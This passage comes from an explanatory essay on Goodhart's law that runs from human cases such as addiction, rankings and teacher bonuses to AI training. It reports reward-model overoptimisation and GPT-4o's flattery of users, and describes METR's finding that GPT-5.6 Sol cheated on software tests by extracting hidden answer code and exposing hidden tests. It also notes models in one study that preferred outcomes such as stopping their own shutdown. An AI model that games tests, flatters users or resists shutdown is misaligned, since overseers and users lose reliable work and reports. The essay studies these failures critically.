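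If there were no fakes and the errors were small compared with the differences in quality, she could safely choose from the top. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call this case benign, but note that the mathematical results cover only particular patterns of error. They also argue that nobody can know in advance which case applies to a general-purpose AI system, because that would require a formula for what people really want. They think the strong form is a plausible default, since errors could grow along any dimension the proxy leaves unconstrained. This is a reason for caution, but being unable to measure the errors doesn't show that they are large.

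Causal and adversarial failures don't depend on random error. A teacher who changes her pupils' marks makes them useless as a measure of learning, even if they were perfectly accurate before. Manheim and Garrabrant's example of an adversarial failure is a story about colonial India, where the British authorities supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to collect it, and there ended up being more snakes than before the reward. In both cases, someone raised the measure without serving its purpose.

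The omitted-attribute theorem holds even without luck, cheating or faulty measurement. In the website example, revenue and quality are both valuable, and the software can measure both perfectly. The theorem most closely resembles the extremal variant, because someone who had seen only the first three rows of the table would think that true utility always rises with the proxy. The match isn't exact, since Manheim and Garrabrant describe extremal failure as a result of choosing among existing states, while the software creates new ones. The attributes that the proxy omits are sacrificed first, and Neth suggests that the theorem may help to explain why a correlation between a proxy and a goal disappears under pressure.

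### When a proxy is harmless

Maximising a proxy does no harm if the best possible state has none of the omitted attributes. In another of Neth's examples, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, the proxy is *y*, and *x* and *y* can't be negative or add up to more than 5. Because a unit of *y* is always worth twice as much as a unit of *x*, true utility is highest with 5 of *y* and none of *x*, which is also the result of maximising the proxy. The best state is unlikely to have none of the omitted attributes when they matter and each further unit of the others adds less utility than the last.

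A proxy is also safe if the omitted attributes cannot change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that true utility then rises with the proxy, provided that the proxy values its own attributes correctly when the others are fixed. If the software had to keep diversity and well-being at 6 each, it could raise the website's total from 16 to 19.5, but no further. However, it is difficult to hold an attribute constant when nobody can measure it.

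Even if the omitted attributes can change, a proxy may be safe for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure how much spending a small amount of resources on each attribute would add to true utility. In the website example, revenue and quality start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each. At that point, spending on revenue or quality adds three times as much utility as spending the same amount on diversity or well-being. A proxy of revenue and quality will therefore improve things at first, as long as the software wastes nothing. Once all four attributes reach 5, they are equally worth spending on, and pursuing the same proxy further does harm. If the designer had chosen diversity and well-being as her proxy, the harm would have begun as soon as the spare resources ran out.

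Finally, maximising the proxy may preserve an omitted attribute if the proxy depends on it indirectly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that reducing any attribute frees resources for the others, but this is not always true. If the website loses advertising revenue when unhappy users leave, software that maximises revenue has to keep users happy enough to stay, but it need not make them any happier.

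## When does one value crowd out the others in human lives?

Software that maximises a website's revenue will do so at the expense of everything its designer left out of the goal. People rarely go that far, because hunger, tiredness and complaints from their families interrupt them. Addiction is the clearest exception. Someone with a severe addiction may keep taking a drug after losing his health, job and marriage because of it, although he still cares about all three.

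### Desires that grow on their own

Some of the best evidence comes from people taking medication for Parkinson's disease. The disease kills brain cells that release dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to one another. Many patients take dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors and make it easier to move. Some of these patients begin to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively.

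The DOMINION study (Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, 2010) of 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada found at least one such disorder in 17.1% of patients taking an agonist and 6.9% of the others. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found a similar difference among 470 patients in Luxembourg (15.4% and 6.9%).

Overall rates of impulse control problems in Parkinson's disease vary widely with the method. *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients in Shanghai* (Wang, Wei and Xiao, 2016) confirmed a disorder in only nine of 217 patients. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, about 45% reported at least one impulsive behaviour, but the survey counted excessive devotion to a hobby as one.

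Doctors did not assign agonists at random in these studies, so the patients who took them may have differed in other ways from those who did not. But *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study, found that the risk of these disorders rose with the dose. In 2008 Eugenia Mamikonyan and colleagues followed up 12 patients who had stopped taking an agonist or greatly reduced the dose, and 10 no longer had a disorder. The drugs are therefore a likely cause, although most people who take them do not develop these disorders.

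Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, argue that dopamine makes people want things without making them enjoy them more. Many scientists used to think it produced pleasure. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they enjoy a sweet taste. Rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain stopped seeking food, but they still licked their lips when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food more eagerly but showed no more enjoyment of it.

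According to this theory, repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems react more strongly to reminders of the drug. Their desire for it can keep growing while their enjoyment stays the same, and can return years after they stop. In a ten-year study that Robinson and Berridge describe, people who became addicted to alcohol wanted it more and more, but liked it about as much as before.

Desire can even grow for something that causes only pain. Researchers stimulated part of a rat's brain whenever it encountered a rod that gave electric shocks. The rat kept returning to touch the rod, and climbed over a barrier to reach it. A utility function fitted to the rat's choices would give the rod a high value, although the rat showed no sign of enjoying the shocks.

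Other researchers put more weight on withdrawal, habit or poor self-control in explaining addiction. Robinson and Berridge accept that all of these contribute, but note that people often relapse long after withdrawal has ended. Habit alone also seems too simple an explanation, because finding money for drugs and someone to sell them can take a lot of ingenuity.

### Addicts still respond to incentives

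If an addict valued a drug absolutely, no price or reward would affect how much he took. In 1994 Stephen Higgins and colleagues gave 40 people the same treatment for cocaine addiction, and offered half of them vouchers for clean urine tests. That half went 11.7 weeks without cocaine on average, and the other half 6.0 weeks. Smokers also respond to prices, whether or not they plan ahead as the theory of rational addiction claims. A common estimate for rich countries is that a 10% price rise reduces smoking by about 4%.

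How strongly an addiction grips someone also depends on circumstances. The sociologist Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had become addicted to narcotics in Vietnam and found that only about 12% relapsed into addiction within three years of coming home. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving during a long flight, when they know they cannot smoke, but begin to crave a cigarette as landing approaches.

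Robinson and Berridge agree that addicts respond to incentives, and that many people who misuse drugs when young stop by their thirties or forties. They still call severe addiction compulsive, because the desire distorts a person's choices even though he can sometimes resist it. For example, someone with an independent 98% chance of resisting each temptation has only a 13% chance of resisting 100 in a row, so he would probably relapse.

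An addict's other values therefore keep some influence, which is why vouchers can help him. How often he is tempted matters as well as how strongly, so avoiding reminders of the drug may help him more than resolving to resist it.

### When a score replaces a value

John, Caldwell and McCoy (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that anything that pursues goals risks being misled by a proxy. A score can come to dominate someone's decisions without any drug. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes people whose values are subtle or still developing and who encounter a simplified version of them, often a number. Value capture happens when they let that version dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own lives.

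One of his cases comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied American law schools. Before the magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking the schools, applicants often visited them or read about their aims. Some schools specialised in research, and others in corporate law or helping poor communities. Choosing between them made applicants think about what sort of lawyer they wanted to be. After the rankings appeared, most applicants seemed to want only to get into the highest-ranked school they could.

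The schools changed too, because they lost donations and applicants when they fell in the rankings. Nguyen distinguishes this from value capture, since a dean might pursue a higher rank while privately thinking it meaningless. It is harder to tell what the applicants valued. Employers also care about the rankings, so an applicant might want a high-ranked school only for the job it could lead to. We could test this by offering her two schools with equally good job prospects and seeing whether she still chose the higher-ranked one over the one that suited her better.

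A score suits an institution because it means the same thing everywhere and strangers can understand it. Nguyen thinks these qualities make it a poor personal value. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He came home from his trips happy once he began looking for elegant climbs instead and trying to do them gracefully. Someone who adopts a score without changing it can't make this kind of adjustment.

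Scores have a good defence, much of which Nguyen accepts. A score can help people do what they already wanted to do. Many buy step counters, for example, because they know that counting their steps will get them out of the house. Shared targets also help large groups work together. A country trying to vaccinate its population needs a number that every clinic understands, and would gain little from letting each clinic define success for itself.

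A woman who uses a step count is not experiencing value capture if she still asks every few months whether it is making her healthier, and would give it up if the walking hurt her knees. But Nguyen has heard many people say that they began this way and realised years later that they had forgotten about health. Such forgetting may be more likely when people see the score every day and the other benefits are hard to notice.

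### Paying for what can be measured

Measures can also distort what people do without changing what they value. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker with several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. A bonus for a measured task gives her more reason to work on it. Whether she then does less work on the others depends on how the tasks affect one another.

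Suppose a teacher chooses how much effort to put into preparing pupils for tests (*t*) and into everything else (*c*). Each unit of effort on either gives her 9 units of satisfaction, and a bonus adds 3 for each unit of *t*. The cost of her effort is

½*t*² + ½*c*² + *k* × *t* × *c*.

If *k* is positive, work on one task makes the other more tiring, perhaps because both have to fit into the same lessons. If it is negative, work on one makes the other easier. Without the bonus, she increases each kind of effort until one more unit would cost her 9. With it, she increases *t* until one more unit would cost her 12:

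| How the tasks interact | Test preparation, without and with bonus | Everything else, without and with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (*k* = ½) | 6 → 10 | 6 → 4 |
| They are independent (*k* = 0) | 9 → 12 | 9 → 9 |
| They help each other (*k* = −½) | 18 → 22 | 18 → 20 |

Holmström and Milgrom showed that when tasks compete for a worker's effort and the unmeasured one is important enough, an employer may do best to pay a fixed salary with no bonus. This may help explain why many jobs offer weaker incentives than one would expect from simpler economic theories.

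Field studies have found both harmful and helpful effects. In 2010 Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer reported an experiment in Kenya that gave teachers prizes for their pupils' exam results. In the second year, pupils in the prize schools scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher on the exams that determined the prizes, but no better on other exams. Their teachers held more exam-preparation sessions, but came to school no more often and set no more homework. The gains did not last after the prizes ended.

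Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman got a much better result in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where they offered teachers bonuses for improving pupils' scores in mathematics and language. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics, enough to move an average pupil above about 61% of the others, and 0.17 higher in language. They also scored 0.11 higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies, although teachers earned nothing extra for these subjects. One likely reason is that a child who reads better can learn more in every lesson.

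Studies of targets in medicine also differ on whether other care suffers. In 2004 the British government began paying family doctors for meeting targets. Tim Doran and colleagues found in 2011 that, after three years, 14 of 23 rewarded kinds of care were better than earlier trends predicted, while unrewarded care was worse. The whole country joined the scheme at once, so they had no comparison group. Carol Propper and colleagues could compare English hospitals, which faced strict targets for waiting times, with Scottish ones, which didn't. They reported in 2010 that waiting times had fallen in England without any apparent harm to other care.

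A target therefore does not necessarily make neglected work worse. The danger is greatest when measured and unmeasured tasks compete for the same hours, and when people can raise the measure without doing the job better. Studies may miss some of the harm because researchers can only report damage to things that somebody has measured.

### Looking for the best

Some people create this problem for themselves by always trying to choose the best. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon contrasted this with "satisficing", which means looking until you find something good enough. He thought people had to satisfice because they could not examine every possibility.

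Even someone who could examine every option should often stop early. Suppose a woman is looking for a job, offers are equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100, and finding each one takes time and worry worth 2 points. Once she has an offer worth 80, the next has a 20% chance of being better, by 10 points on average, so her expected gain from finding it is 2 points, which only makes up for the time and worry. She should therefore accept the first offer worth at least 80. On average, she will need five offers and get a job worth 90, or 80 after subtracting the time and worry. If she tried to maximise only the job's value and held out for at least 99, she would need 100 offers on average and lose 200 points in time and worry.

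Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, designed a questionnaire to identify "maximisers", people who look for the best option. Across seven samples, people with higher scores tended to be less happy and less satisfied with their lives, and to have more regrets.

Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006), in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, asked students who were looking for jobs most of the same questions. They began with 548 students at 11 American universities and colleges, but far fewer had accepted a job and reported a salary by the end. Students who scored in the top half got jobs paying $44,515 on average, compared with $37,085 for the rest. Yet they were less satisfied with those jobs, rating them 7.02 on a nine-point scale, compared with 7.58 for the rest.

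The maximisers had relied more on other people's advice and on rankings of employers. They had also spent more time imagining jobs they were not pursuing, which seemed to explain much of their dissatisfaction. However, the students gave these ratings as they accepted their offers, so the study could not show how they felt after a year of work. The students were also not randomly assigned a way of searching, so anxiety, for example, may have led some of them both to look at more jobs and to worry more about the one they took.

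The questionnaire itself may also be at fault. Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008), in *Are maximizers really unhappy?*, noticed that it asks whether people fantasise about living a different life, and whether they find it hard to write letters to friends. Neither question has much to do with wanting the best, and an unhappy person might well say yes to both. They wrote a new questionnaire that asks more directly about trying to find the best option, and gave both to 191 students:

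| Correlation with | Original questionnaire | New questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | −0.24 | 0.04 |
| Indecisiveness | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Regret | 0.45 | 0.27 |

People who scored as maximisers on the new questionnaire were as satisfied with their lives as anyone else, but they still had more regrets. The new questionnaire was also better than the old one at predicting how much information people gathered before deciding. In 2016 Schwartz and Nathan Cheek proposed separating the goal of getting the best from the habit of searching through many alternatives. High standards probably do less harm than being unable to stop searching.

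### Trying to do the most good

Wanting the best is more demanding when the goal is to help others, because there is always someone else to help. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for ways to do the most good. Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found it, has argued against pure maximisation and suggests aiming for most of the good we can do instead of all of it.

The website example shows why settling for slightly less than the maximum could make a large difference. Suppose a woman can choose any levels of charity work and of everything else in her life, as long as their squares add up to at most 100. If she does as much good as possible, her charity work reaches 10 and she has nothing left for her health, friends or family. If she settles for 99% of that good, everything else can reach 1.4, and at 90% it can reach 4.4. She gives up far more of the rest of her life for the last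 few per cent of the good than for the first few.

In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord also warned that someone with great influence and a bad character may do enormous damage by taking too many risks or trampling on others. His example was Sam Bankman-Fried, who promised to give away most of the fortune he made from his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. People dispute whether he really meant to maximise the good, so his case is better evidence about reckless ambition than about altruism.

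A defender of maximisation can reply that someone who harms her family or cheats her customers has not done the most good. On this view, she should count honesty, friendship and the risk of being wrong, and then maximise the total. The reply is sound in theory, but nobody has a complete list of what matters or knows how much weight each item deserves. A firm rule against fraud may protect others when a person's calculations are wrong, and she is least likely to notice her mistake when she badly wants her plan to succeed.

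Another reply is that doing "most of the good" can still be very demanding. If one charity saves ten times as many lives per pound as another, a donor who chooses the second does only 10% of the good she could have done. Ord's advice gives her a reason to keep some money and time for herself, but hardly any reason to choose the worse charity.

### What stops people from going to extremes

Satiation is the simplest limit on a desire. Someone who has eaten enough pizza wants no more. Some people are born without leptin, a hormone that helps the body register that it has enough fat. Robinson and Berridge write that these people crave food constantly, even when they are obese, and that pictures or smells of food still excite their brains after a meal.

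People also get tired of one food before they are full. In 1984 Barbara Rolls and colleagues found that people consumed about 60% more calories in a four-course meal when the courses differed than when they were all the same. Money, followers and steps have no such limit. Someone who is tired of walking will still always see 12,000 steps as better than 11,000.

Competing needs are a second limit, because most become more urgent when neglected. A man absorbed in his work will eventually have to eat and sleep. The website's software receives no such signal when community well-being falls. But even a strong need can go unmet. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats an hour a day to press one lever for food or another for electrical stimulation of the brain. Some rats chose the stimulation and starved. Needs such as friendship are easier to ignore than hunger, since a neglected friend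 may stop calling.

Other people are the third limit. A wife may notice that her husband is gambling before he admits it, and colleagues can refuse to take part in a fraud. Other people also have their own values, and usually want some of a person's time and money for them. This limit is weaker when everyone around a person cares about the same measure. A student who turns down a higher-ranked law school may have to explain her choice to her parents, friends and future employers, who have all seen the same rankings.

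## Do AI systems trained on a score neglect what the score leaves out?

The website that gave up community well-being for revenue was invented, but companies do train real AI systems on incomplete scores. To train a chatbot, a company typically asks people which of two replies they prefer and uses their answers to build a reward model, a program that predicts how much people would like any reply. The company then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score highly. The reward model is a proxy for people's preferences, because it learns from a limited number of comparisons and people comparing two replies don't notice everything that matters to them.

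### When a learned score stops helping

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a company can push such a score before pushing it further does harm. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive. The gold model compared pairs of replies and always picked the one it scored higher, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then pushed a language model towards replies that a small reward model scored highly, and recorded the gold model's scores for the same replies. Both scores rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the small model's score kept rising.

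They pushed in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* replies and a program keeps the one with the highest score from the small reward model. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that high-scoring replies become more likely. In both cases, they measured how far the replies had moved from the original model's by a distance *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is a standard measure of how much the probabilities of different replies have changed. For best-of-*n* sampling it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms. The gold score *R*, starting from 0, closely followed these formulas:

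best-of-*n*: *R* = *d* × (α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d* × (α − β log *d*)

Here α reflects how much the early optimisation helps, and β how quickly further optimisation does harm. Their values depend on the method and the reward model. With best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score peaks when *d* is α ÷ 2β and is back at 0 when *d* is twice that. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, both invented, the results are:

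| Replies to choose from | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

Luck alone can't easily explain the fall. If the small reward model's errors were independent of quality and followed a bell curve, like the luck in the basketball coach's trial game, the gold score would keep rising, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that either the errors followed a different pattern or another variant of Goodhart's law was involved.

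Larger reward models and more data raised the peak gold score, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. In reinforcement learning, companies often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Here the penalty worked like stopping the optimisation early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings.

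No attribute was deliberately left out of the score in this experiment. The small reward models received the same replies as the gold model but learned its preferences imperfectly. Because the gold model was not a person, the experiment could not measure anything that the gold model itself left out.

### How much the data can support

Later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They also found that combining several reward models, or treating uncertain scores pessimistically, can reduce the harm. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) summarise this work in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and ask how far a company should optimise when it has a limited number of comparisons.

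Their theory treats the quality of each possible reply as a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. One comparison gives information about two replies, so *M* comparisons give information about at most 2*M*. The company can't do better, on average, than choosing the best of those, and the best of many draws from a bell curve is only slightly better than the best of a few. Moving the chatbot only a small distance from its original behaviour also limits the gain. Together, the two limits mean that average quality can rise by no more than

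σ × √(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*pM*)),

where *K* is the divergence allowed and *p* is the share of replies that would suit a given prompt.

If every reply suits every prompt, 1,000 comparisons can support a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million can support 5.4. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the limit by less than 40%. With 1,000 comparisons, allowing a divergence above about 7.6 brings no further benefit, because the amount of data then limits the gain more tightly than the divergence does.

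Aouad and colleagues tested the formula's shape with a gold model of 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. An upper limit explains why gains run out, but not why the gold score falls. The amount of optimisation a company can safely do depends on how much people have told it, and grows very slowly with each extra comparison.

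### Approval from users

A chatbot's users can supply much more data than paid judges. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

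According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes in the GPT-4o update together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user can rate a reply as soon as she has read it, but may discover only months later that she should not have taken the advice.

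OpenAI also trained the model on other signals, such as whether answers were correct, so the failure looks more like giving honesty too little weight than leaving it out altogether. The effect of the thumbs-up ratings is hard to isolate, because OpenAI had changed how the model used memory and recent data as well. It described its explanation as an early assessment.

Testing before the release didn't prevent the mistake. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations required for release measured flattery, and the trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, users' choices between replies and how much they used the model. A flattering model could do well on all three. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the favourable numbers, and later called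 this "the wrong call".

### Clicks and stated preferences

Social media companies have used people's behaviour as a score for much longer. In 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply, retweet or linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. These predictions don't directly measure whether the user is glad to have seen the tweet.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether the difference matters. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each user, plus the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

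The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and those about politics showed more hostility to the other side, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Yet the participants did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose.

The researchers asked users, which tested whether people prefer the angriest tweets from the accounts they follow, in which case the algorithm would be serving them well. The answers count against this explanation, at least for politics. The comparison with recent tweets could not test it, because that comparison only allows for the fact that people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any system.

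A defender of the algorithm could say that people give respectable answers in surveys but show what they like by what they read. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm ranked their tweets. The audit can't show which evidence is better, but time spent is a poor guide on its own, because people can keep doing something they want to stop, like the smoker who wants to quit. The algorithm's tweets made readers happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious, so some of them were welcome.

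Milli and colleagues also worked out what each person would have seen if Twitter had ranked the collected tweets by her own answers. That feed was less angry, partisan and hostile, but it may also have shown her more tweets she already agreed with. A score based on her stated wishes also leaves out any benefit she would get from hearing the other side when she doesn't ask to.

### Passing a test without doing the task

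Programming seems easier to score, because a computer can run the program and check its output. But a model can pass the check without solving the problem. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, saw this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted unfinished work containing code to reveal the hidden tests.

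METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts in which it had detected cheating:

| Cheating counts as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
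| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, both from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The highest would put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead of both. Based on other test results from OpenAI and the general trend, METR thought the model was not significantly more capable than its best rivals.

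METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. Goodhart's law predicts this kind of failure. The tests were a proxy for solving the problem, and the model raised the proxy directly, like the teacher who changes her pupils' marks. However, METR did not observe which part of the model's training caused the cheating. It also noted that the instructions and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

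An obvious response is to penalise cheating during training. The difficulty is that a developer can penalise only the cheating it detects, so the number of detected cases is a proxy as well. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models seemed much better behaved, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions.)

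### Neglecting a goal that the score includes

Adding every goal to the score may not be enough either. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026), in *BioBlue*, gave language models simple tasks with several goals and reported a separate score for each goal after every step. They tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Neither was trained on the tasks. Each model read the rules and the full record of its earlier actions and scores, then replied with one or two numbers. It attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps in each attempt:

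| Task | A good strategy | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest a resource that grows back | Take a steady amount that leaves the stock high | GPT-4o mini took too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
| Keep one quantity near a target | Add to it only when it is low | Both mostly succeeded |
| Keep two quantities near their targets | Do the same for each | Both pushed one quantity far past its target in some runs, or neglected one |
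| Divide up to 10 units a step between two totals, each with diminishing returns | Keep the totals about equal | Both tended to put everything into one total |

In one run of the third task, GPT-4o mini began well but soon started adding to one quantity that was already too high. From step 31 it added 15, then 20, 25, 30 and 35. By step 99 it was adding 325, and the quantity was 10,984 above its target of 100. The model earned 1 point for each unit it added and lost 10 for each unit of distance from the target, so on that step it earned 325 points and lost 109,840.

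In a run of the fourth task, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first. From step 11, it added all 10 units to the same total at every step, and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154 instead of about 615 each. On the last step, it gained less than 1 point from this and lost 460 in penalties for imbalance. Telling the models explicitly to balance the two totals improved the results, but some runs still failed.

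The models succeeded at first and failed later, which suggests that they had understood the tasks. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the same experiments, adds that a model rarely recovered once it had started to fail, although some runs succeeded to the end. The researchers give no overall failure rates because, they say, runs fail at different times and may favour either goal, so an average would hide the pattern. This is a good reason to show individual runs, but they could still have counted how many of the ten failed. Others can do so from the logs they published.

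Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to those of a machine that maximises a single goal without limit. Some of their examples better fit another of their explanations, that the models were copying patterns in their recent answers. The additions of 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 look like a number series. In a different run of the same task, GPT-4o mini added 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 to a quantity that was already more than 200 too high, though a maximiser would have no reason to count down. In the harvesting task, the same model kept repeating 2, 3, 4 when it could have taken 5 on every step without reducing the stock.

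A later version of *BioBlue* also favours copying as the explanation in its abstract, but doesn't say why copying causes these failures only when there are several goals. Researchers could test the explanation by hiding the record of earlier actions, which the models don't need for the tasks. If the failures disappeared, copying would be the likely cause. Other explanations are harder to check. One is that companies train models on weighted sums of goals, which can make it best to put all effort into one goal.

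The failures are surprising because the tasks required no difficult reasoning. But tasks this simple are a poor guide to how a model would manage a budget or a hospital. A manager rarely acts by producing a hundred bare numbers in a row, a format in which a model can easily start copying a pattern. Both models also date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best ones now, so the results may not apply to current systems.

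### Do language models have utility functions of their own?

The function that best describes a trained model's choices may differ from the score a company uses in training. In 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tried to measure that function directly in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a coffee mug, receiving $5,000 or stopping an attempt to shut the model down. They then asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, repeating the question 20 times for each selected pair, ten times in each order.

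Since a model's answers can vary, they gave each outcome a bell curve of utilities instead of a single number. If outcome *x* has an average utility of μ*x* and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of σ²*x*, and similarly for *y*, the probability of choosing *x* is

Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ²*x* + σ²*y*)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

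They fitted these utilities to some of the comparisons and used them to predict others. For GPT-4o the predictions were right 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a circle like the apple, pear and orange. More capable models were generally more consistent and came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have acquired value systems, some of them disturbing. For example, models sometimes valued AI systems above humans.

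The method makes preferences look more complete than they may be. The models had to answer A or B and had no option for outcomes they could not rank, as the graduate could not rank law and the clarinet. Averaging over the two orders also hides some instability. If a model always picks the outcome listed first, it chooses each one half the time, and the method records indifference.

Changes of wording raise a similar problem. In 2025 Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported that language models' answers to questions about cultural values varied a great deal with the format of the questions. This need not conflict with the consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found. As with the students whose prices depended on their social security numbers, a model's answers could be consistent within each form of question but require a different utility function for each form. To show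 that a model's measured values don't just reflect the wording of the questions, researchers would have to fit the utilities with one wording and use them to predict choices made under several others.

Random answers are also an easy standard to beat. Language models learn from human writing, in which people mostly prefer more money to less and dislike pain. A model that only imitated how people rank outcomes would give fairly consistent answers, and a utility function would fit them well. A good fit supports the modest claim that the model chooses as if it had a utility function, as Friedman and Savage claimed of people. Mazeika and colleagues make the stronger claim that utilities shape what the models produce.

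They support this with evidence from inside the models. They trained simple programs to predict an outcome's fitted utility from a model's internal activity while it processed the outcome's description. The predictions were poor for a small model, but for a large one they were almost as accurate as the utilities fitted to its answers. The large model therefore contains information about how it ranks outcomes, something that observers of human choices can't usually check for in people. But a model could also store how highly people rate each outcome without using this information to decide anything. Researchers could test whether it is used by altering the internal activity and seeing whether the model's choices changed to match.

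## How can an AI objective balance several values?

Software that maximises a website's revenue and quality will sacrifice everything else, and real AI systems have shown milder versions of the same failure. Researchers have proposed changing how the objective combines values, limiting how strongly the system optimises it, building in uncertainty about what the objective is, or no longer using preferences as the target.

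### Combining values so that each still counts

The most common way to combine several values is to give each a weight and add them up. Suppose an AI system divides ten hours of a librarian's time between helping visitors (*a*) and cataloguing books (*b*). If it maximises 0.6*a* + 0.4*b*, an hour with visitors always adds more than an hour of cataloguing, so the system assigns all ten hours to visitors.

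If the system instead maximises 0.6 ln *a* + 0.4 ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm, each further hour on a task adds less than the one before. Extra time raises the objective at a rate of 0.6 ÷ *a* per hour for visitors and 0.4 ÷ *b* per hour for cataloguing. These rates are equal when visitors get six hours and cataloguing gets four, so the system divides the time that way.

Logarithms also make mistakes about the weights less costly. Suppose the librarian's hours really have a constant value, but the designer may have put the weights the wrong way round:

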